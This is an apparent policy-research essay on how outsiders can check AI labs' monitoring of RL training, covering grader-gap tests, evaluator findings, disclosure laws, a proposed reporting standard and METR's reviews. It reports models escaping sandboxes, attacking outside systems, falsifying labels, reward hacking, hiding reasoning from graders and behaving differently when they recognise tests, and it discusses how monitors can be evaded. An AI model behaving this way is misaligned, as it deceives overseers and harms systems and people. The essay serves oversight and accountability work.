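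The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward one style of code, $f$, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

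where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ the other authority's, and $\neg f$ the opposite style. If the first copy used style $f$ in 70% of tasks and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

In checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3, the grader gap tended to grow during RL. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed less and stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it thought graders rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

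The researchers checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. That version's gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 run focused on capabilities and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how reward-seeking the released o3 was. The method is still promising for outside review because it can detect a change during training without anyone reading the episodes. Outsiders can already compare a finished open model with a modified copy. To do the same with a closed model, they would need the lab's permission to fine-tune it, as well as earlier checkpoints to see when the change happened.

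### What outside testers have found

Outside testing has added facts to a lab's account. After seeing Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the lab's testing partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5, an earlier release, had done the same in the same evaluation. The partner fixed the flaw that allowed this before testing Claude Opus 5, so nobody knows whether that model would have done it too.

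Mythos 5.1 did this in one of thousands of trials, so whether a tester sees it depends largely on luck. If the true rate were one in 5,000, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have about an 18% chance of seeing it. Anthropic's automated audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model across about 2,100 scenarios. The company accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of sessions.

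Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that external evaluators, rather than the internal evaluations in its alignment assessment, caught both the sandbox case and the summer's cybersecurity incidents. This slightly overstates the role of outsiders in finding the cybersecurity incidents. The runs took place in environments supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). But Anthropic's own July review identified the first three incidents. The outside environments gave the models an opportunity to misbehave, but finding the misbehavior still required searching the transcripts.

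Outsiders also test situations that a lab has not tried. OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which checks whether a model will attack nearby systems when its assigned cybersecurity problem is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra made none.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then put Astra in a different simulation of a difficult cybersecurity challenge. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra still attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

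Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test led to a disagreement about its training. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, reads the drop to about zero as a sign that OpenAI papered over specific problems without solving the underlying one. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, although it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The drop fits both accounts. The AISI result makes it somewhat more likely that the improvement was narrow, but it can't show what OpenAI trained on.

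### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research also tested Astra before release and found little misbehaviour. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned.

One reason was that Astra often recognised the tests. It mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. The other reason was that Apollo had only three days with the model and could read its chain of thought on just two of them. Apollo also couldn't compare Astra's awareness with that of its direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to that model's chain of thought.

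Apollo could rely on the half of its samples in which Astra didn't mention a test, but this would exclude only the cases in which Astra wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI applied a similar filter in a simulation of its staff's coding work, where Astra received 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, the reduction was about 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, but it has the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested without saying so. Their tool sometimes invents details, though the signs of suspicion became rarer when they made the test inputs more realistic.

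A model's ability to recognize tests can also make bad results harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI was still investigating this. A model that is careless when it thinks its environment is simulated can still do damage if it is wrong. AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted against real systems.

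### Which monitoring claims tests can refute

Tests work best for checking claims about the finished model, such as a claim that a fix removed a behaviour. Testers can also check Anthropic's argument that its models are bad at keeping things out of the chain of thought, but only if they can read the full reasoning.

A claim that monitoring found nothing is harder to refute. If an outsider shows that a released model sandbags, the lab's statement that its monitoring found no sandbagging becomes less reassuring, but it could still be true. The monitor may have missed the sandbagging, or the model may never have sandbagged in the monitored traffic.

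Bad behaviour in the released model does not prove that the training monitors failed. Anthropic noticed the credential guessing during Mythos 5.1's training, and the released model still guesses credentials. An outsider who discovered this independently might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had missed it. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, because monitoring may have caught the problems, there may have been few to catch, or later training may have suppressed them only in situations that resemble tests.

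Tests on the released model cannot verify claims about the monitoring process itself, such as the share of episodes monitored, the number of alerts, how quickly staff responded, whether a monitor's verdict affected the score, and how often graders could read the chain of thought. For example, they cannot confirm Anthropic's figure of 0.06% for rewarded cheating. If the true rate were ten times higher, the released model might behave a little differently, but outsiders don't know how it would have behaved at 0.06%. To check the figure by testing alone, they would need a second version of the model trained with a known rate of rewarded cheating.

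## What laws and voluntary commitments require labs to disclose

Outsiders can't tell how a lab monitored a model's training by testing the released model, so they depend on what the lab tells them. Four sets of rules are relevant: a California law, a New York law, a European code of practice and an accord between the White House and six companies. None explicitly requires a lab to publish how it monitors training.

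An error let graders read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. A lab that found such an error today could probably keep it from the public under all four sets of rules, although the European code might require the lab to tell a regulator.

| Rule | Who it covers | Time allowed to report an incident | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
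| California: SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Broadly the same developers | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
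| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code voluntary; Act binding, with fines from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (for xAI) | None | None | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

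### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

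The framework must cover ten topics. The one closest to monitoring is how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This topic does not cover training, and a developer can address it in general terms without giving numbers. The transparency report contains mostly basic facts, such as the release date and supported languages. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A lab could meet all these requirements without mentioning RL.

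California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A lab might mention a monitoring error in one of these summaries, but the law does not specify what they must contain and exempts them from public records requests.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. There are four kinds:

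- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

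The 8% error fits none of these definitions. Nobody stole the weights, nobody was hurt, and the mistake was in Anthropic's own code. The last definition comes closest, because exposure can teach a model to hide things from a monitor, but that definition covers only deception by the model.

Mythos Preview's hidden reasoning about how to keep a grader from noticing its actions is more alarming, but it would probably not have to be reported either. The law could apply, because an RL episode is not a test designed to elicit deception. But a lab could reasonably argue that fooling the grader on one task does not make a catastrophe materially more likely, and the lab makes this judgement first. Members of the public can also file reports, but only about incidents they have heard of.

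SB 53's ban on false statements is more useful. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a lab writes that graders never see the chain of thought, then discovers that they saw it in 8% of episodes. The exemption probably protects the original statement if the lab had checked with reasonable care. It would not protect the lab if it repeated the claim after finding the error, although SB 53 lets the lab say nothing about the error.

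The ban applies only to claims about catastrophic risk, so whether it covers a claim about monitoring depends largely on the role monitoring plays in the lab's framework. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), describes an automated monitor of the model's explicit reasoning as "an effective mitigation" once a model begins to have the potential to undermine human control. A false claim about graders and the chain of thought would be easier to connect to catastrophic risk there than at a lab whose framework doesn't rely on the chain of thought. Vague claims are legally safer for any lab, because a phrase like "a significant fraction" would be very hard to prove false.

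The public will learn little from the incident reports either. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise them each year for the governor and legislature, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the information will be anonymised and aggregated. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited", which also seems fair for monitoring.

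### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendments define the developers with the most duties by revenue instead of computing power, which narrows the group.

An incident report must contain the same four items as in California. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists them as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A lab could complete such a report without explaining how its monitors missed the problem or for how long.

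The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering the 8% error. It counted a critical failure of a developer's technical or administrative controls as a safety incident if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. A lab could have argued that the error did not meet that standard, but the definition included failures by the lab as well as the model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts also contained provisions for third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which the final law omits.

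The law could still become stronger, because it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It is unclear whether that authority extends to monitoring of training. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, which could make the law weaker. Both states' laws also face some risk from the federal government. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes an order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

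### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply, but companies that do not sign it must still obey the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

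Signatories to the Code give the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. The model report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and documents its evaluations and safeguards. Companies must assess the risk of loss of control, and the Code mentions chain-of-thought transparency as an example of an emerging safeguard. A thorough report would therefore probably discuss monitoring of training, but the Code does not require specific figures on it.

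The 8% error would not count as a serious incident, a term the Act reserves for events that lead to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But signatories must update a model report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. A lab whose case relied on a candid chain of thought would therefore have to tell the AI Office about the error. In April, Anthropic could have argued that its case did not rely on candid reasoning, in which it put little confidence. That argument would have been harder to make in August, when its case relied on its models being bad at keeping things out of the chain of thought.

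Even then, the public might not find out, because companies publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is the only one of the four that plainly covers monitoring of training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Fourth, a board committee should receive reports from everyone involved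 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The internal team should find problems like the 8% error, and it would then report the error to the board committee. The auditor would do the same if it found the error independently. But the accord does not require anyone to tell the public, or even the government.

It is also unclear how closely the internal team would look at training. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests a scope that includes logging, monitoring and incident response.

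Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for the board committee to hold a first review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, but they may not learn whether its internal standards cover RL.

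There is no penalty for missing the dates. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish companies that break it, though he added that they can't simply ignore such codes. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, the head of an assessment firm, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable when each company hires its own auditor.

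The administration has a separate framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether federal reviewers examine how labs monitor training.

### Whistleblowers

If a lab publishes something false about its monitoring, its own staff are the most likely to notice. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain problems, or using contracts to stop them from reporting. These employees can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer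 has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Luskin (2025) welcomes this kind of provision in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

Breaking the Act is a separate ground, which helps with claims about monitoring. An employee who knows that a lab has misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk does not also have to show that anyone is in danger.

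However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An engineer who maintains grading code could be the first to see a chain of thought in a grader's input and still not qualify. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had narrowed the protection to "only certain people that work in certain parts" of a company. An older California law protects employees in general when they report a suspected violation of the law. The engineer could use it to report an illegally misleading statement, but not a dangerous practice that breaks no law.

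A lab may break no law by keeping quiet about an honest mistake. If Anthropic had not disclosed the 8% error, an employee who wanted to report it would have had to argue that it created a catastrophic danger or made an earlier statement misleading. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and does not include journalists or outside researchers among the protected recipients. The public would probably learn of a false statement only if officials acted on the report or the lab corrected itself after learning of the complaint.

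In the EU, the AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

### What scorecards measure

Outside groups also put pressure on labs by grading them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The December 2025 edition added indicators on monitoring. The average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company's total score doesn't show whether it disclosed anything about its RL episodes.

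The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes an indicator on internal monitoring and control in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025, it summed up Google DeepMind's approach as "Early sketch of a plan without technical details". In the full index that December, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no other company scored above a D.

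The indicator relies heavily on published policies, so a lab could score higher by publishing a detailed plan and monitoring only 1% of its episodes than by monitoring all of them and publishing nothing. Scorecards are a reasonable way to reward disclosure, but they can't measure the monitoring itself until labs publish comparable figures.

### A reporting standard

A useful standard would be a fixed list of items that every lab fills in for every model, so readers can see what a lab left blank. The examples in this table come from an invented lab.

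| Item | What the lab states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of episodes each monitor reads, and how the lab selects them | 40% of 10 million RL episodes, selected at random |
| Definitions | What counts as a case, with borderline examples | Editing a test counts; opening a test file does not |
| Denominators | The unit, and the count at each stage from episode to confirmed case | 4 million episodes read; 8,000 flagged; 2,000 of those reviewed at random; 400 confirmed |
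| Recall | Share of real cases the whole process catches, for each behaviour, and how the lab tested it | 50%, on 200 planted episodes that the monitor's developers had not seen |
| Severity rules | Each level, its threshold, and who assigns it | Level 3 if the model disables a safeguard; two reviewers must agree |
| Known gaps | Which episodes no monitor could read, and why | Logging failed in 0.1% of episodes, mostly very long ones |
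| Changes since the last report | New monitors, prompts or definitions, with old and new results on the same episodes | The new monitor flags 8,000 episodes; the old one flags 5,000 |
| Errors found | What failed, when it began, how staff found it, and which models it affected | Graders could read the chain of thought in 2% of episodes from March to May; a routine check revealed this |
| Redactions | The place, subject and reason for each cut | Names of two environments, as trade secrets |

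These figures let a reader work out a rate instead of trusting the lab's summary. Reviewers confirmed 400 of the 2,000 flags they read, or 20%. If the same share of all 8,000 flags is real, the monitor caught about 1,600 cases. Adjusting for recall gives a true rate of

$$\frac{8{,}000 \times 0.2}{4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5} = 0.08\%$$

The lab could have used the same records to report a rate of 0.01%, eight times lower, by dividing its 400 confirmed cases by the four million episodes.

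The entry on changes would help explain revised numbers. For example, Anthropic would also have to give its August figure for exposed episodes in Mythos Preview under the April definition. The entry on errors would also cover facts missing from the April disclosure, such as the number of exposed episodes that preference models had scored.

Outsiders still couldn't confirm most of these entries, but they could notice when two reports contradict each other, and an auditor could compare the entries with the lab's records.

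Labs could give the standard some legal force without a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and to describe how they incorporate industry best practices. If a lab wrote the standard into its framework, leaving out a known error or inventing a recall figure could break the law. The lab could later drop the standard, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The accord's signatories could also take up the standard at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold to establish standards for AI safety.

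### Objections to the standard

Labs can reasonably object that exact totals are trade secrets. The total number of RL episodes gives competitors an idea of how much a lab invests in RL, and OpenAI left the scale of its affected runs out of its post on exposure for this reason. But most of these items don't require exact totals. A lab can give coverage and recall as percentages, and explain how an error happened without revealing the size of the run.

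Readers sometimes need the total number of episodes, for example to judge how much a model could have learned from a small exposure. The lab could then publish a range and give an auditor the exact number. A range of 10 million to 100 million episodes would leave a reader's estimate uncertain by a factor of ten, but that is much better than no estimate.

SB 53 has a sensible rule for anything else a lab wants to withhold. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

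A more serious concern is that publishing a monitor's weaknesses could help models evade it. Labs may train future models on text that includes these reports. In the joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, copies of o3 changed how they wrote code after training on invented documents about what graders reward. A model could plausibly also act on what it reads about monitors. People trying to corrupt a lab's training data could use the same information.

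Specific details, such as a monitor's exact prompt or a gap that the lab has not yet closed, are the most dangerous to publish. Labs should be able to withhold these from the public and give them to an auditor, then publish each gap once they have closed it. Overall coverage and recall are much less useful for evasion. A model that has learned that a monitor reads a random 40% of episodes still can't predict whether the monitor will read the current one. Labs could also filter the reports out of their training data, although Anthropic's trouble with data exclusion suggests they shouldn't rely on this. Anthropic has already published several kinds of hack that its monitor missed, so it evidently considers some of this information safe to release.

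The standard could also penalise candour. As with incident rates, the labs that search hardest for problems may look worst. They may also face legal trouble, so a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to search less. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Requiring every lab to report the same items would reduce this problem, because a lab that had not searched would have to say so. Regulators could also waive fines for errors that a lab finds and reports promptly. Similarly, US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. A waiver for labs should not cover a company that knew a statement it had published was false and did not correct it.

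## What reviewers with private access have been able to check

Labs sometimes let outside reviewers see unpublished material. METR, the evaluation group whose staff member attacked Anthropic's internal-use monitoring, has described several of these arrangements in detail, including what it could not check. Its reviewers have read unredacted reports, questioned staff and searched raw transcripts, but most of what they learned about training came from the labs' answers.

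### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released two reviews alongside it, one by an internal team and one by METR.

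METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report and its planned redactions, which the team could discuss with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. The team later received a draft review by Anthropic's internal team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

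Early in the process, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its assessment was likely to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption about training was that the model had never received a negative reward directly on its chain of thought for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour. Another was that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.

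METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers.

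One interview is a weak check. If one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, an interview with one of them chosen at random would miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten such interviews would all miss it only about 11% of the time. These figures assume random selection, and volunteers are not a random sample.

METR then asked for more detail on five topics, including evidence that Anthropic's monitors were accurate. Anthropic supplied some of this detail, but METR does not describe it. METR considered running the monitors on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaviour, but concluded after consulting Anthropic's researchers that the behaviours were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect. It recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on deliberately misaligned models or on incidents that people had found. Anthropic's April 2026 test on known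 reward hacks was similar, though METR's advice may not have prompted it.

Anthropic also shared estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, along with some of its method, but METR could not directly verify the numbers. The comparison mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the earlier models' good record.

### The answer that Anthropic revised

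In its checklist answers, Anthropic described the training pressure on the chain of thought as negligible. After METR asked about the extent of this pressure, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been negligible. Parts of the risk report changed as a result.

This is the clearest public example of a lab correcting a claim about training after a reviewer questioned it. METR asked Anthropic for details to support a vague word, and Anthropic's staff found that the word was probably wrong. METR does not describe inspecting any training code or grader inputs. Anthropic's first answer may well have been sincere, so a reviewer checking only for honesty could have accepted it.

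The correction also affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that a model may not need complex reasoning to keep quiet about a misaligned goal. RL could teach it not to mention the goal, especially if training had discouraged such thoughts. METR rated this a significant issue, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

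METR also disputed Anthropic's evidence that training had not taught Opus 4 to hide its reward hacking. Anthropic had trained the model against the hacks it caught, which could have taught the model to hack more discreetly. But mentions of hacking in the chain of thought had fallen at the same rate as hacks in the code, and Anthropic expected the mentions to fall faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacking. METR was not convinced, since it is not obvious how the two rates should compare in such a model. Both rates also covered only the hacking that Anthropic had caught.

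METR could not say how strong the pressure on the chain of thought had been, and it relied on Anthropic's second investigation much as it had relied on the first answer. Anthropic later had trouble finding every source of exposure in newer models, which suggests that its second answer may also have been incomplete.

### Checking redactions

Reviewers can check redactions much more thoroughly than training. METR had both the full and redacted texts, so it could confirm that the cuts were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It also judged whether the stated reasons for the cuts were accurate, whether the cuts fairly balanced commercial interests and transparency, and whether they hid anything relevant to its disagreements. The only cuts that mattered to its assessment were about differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of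 that material to the public version.

This check covers only what Anthropic included in the full report. If that report never gave the share of RL episodes that monitors read, comparing the two versions would not reveal it.

The public also didn't see how much the report changed during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had addressed many of the original points, and METR had added some new ones. Under its non-disclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic checked the review before publication and made no changes.

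### The 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the full text of the report, including five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and asked for more information on over two dozen points. It published reviews of both the original draft and the revised one, and listed the issues that Anthropic's revisions had resolved. This is an improvement on the pilot, because readers can see what was wrong with the report before the reviewers helped to fix it. METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the original draft.

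The review contains one new fact about how Anthropic checks its training environments. Anthropic had scanned them for incentives to seek power or pursue broad goals in the world. METR initially rated the information about this scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then privately shared the scan's results, details of a human review and the results of further scans. It also told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of environments and that staff had done a basic manual review of those. METR then downgraded the issue to minor. In its April update, Anthropic described a similar check for Mythos Preview but gave no failure rate.

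In other cases, readers learn that an answer satisfied METR but not what the answer was. METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests for help with AI safety research than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR marked the issue as resolved. Knowing this is useful to readers who trust METR's judgement, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can assess the explanation.

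Private answers can also make a reviewer less confident. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments on secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to keep secrets, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

Several of METR's recommendations were about monitoring. At the time, Anthropic monitored 10% of internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and METR advised raising this to nearly 100%. The August sampling rates on rud.is suggest that Anthropic later widened this coverage. METR also suggested that Anthropic have people attack its scan of RL environments to find weaknesses, and use several different models for the scan in case one missed something important.

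METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

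METR's review, finished in March 2026, did not raise the larger of the errors that had exposed Opus 4.6's chain of thought to graders. Anthropic disclosed that error a month later, and presumably had not yet found it during the review or had not told METR. A reviewer who questions staff can learn only what the staff know or are prompted to investigate. To find the error independently, METR would have needed to see what the graders saw. Even then, at Anthropic's later estimate of 0.2% of episodes, a reviewer reading 100 random grader inputs would have had only about an 18% chance of seeing a case.

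### A survey result that looked stronger than it was

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats a survey of 16 Anthropic employees as the main evidence for that argument. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools.

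METR received the survey questions, which made the result look much weaker. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees had initially given higher answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't fully judge whether anyone had felt pressure to change their answer.

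METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic had also shared results from monitoring its own pace of progress, and METR found the published summary generally consistent with those results.

Anthropic's summary of the survey was mostly accurate, but readers still needed the question sheet to see how little the survey ruled out. The survey was not about monitoring RL, but the same problem could easily arise there, because the meaning of an incident rate could depend just as much on the prompt and severity scale used to produce it.

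Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR did reword one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a review. According to its *Updates*, METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, in October and November.

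### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than a particular release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

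METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, then a public report covering all four. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose publicly. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one very hard to stop.

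The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR therefore had more editorial independence than in its reviews for Anthropic. Even so, METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Any company could leave without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn. The four that stayed may have had less to hide than a company that left, and readers can't tell whether any did leave. The option to leave probably made it easier to recruit participants, which is a fair reason to offer it in a pilot, but it would be a serious flaw in a permanent system.

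Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that companies had removed, without any note in the text, a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. A reader who wants to assess one company's monitoring may care about details that barely affect a conclusion about all four companies.

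The pilot mainly covered models in use inside companies, so it provides little evidence about how labs monitor RL. But it shows that four competing labs will let outsiders read raw chains of thought from unreleased models, which makes it harder to argue that labs couldn't give the same access to training episodes.

### Six days at OpenAI

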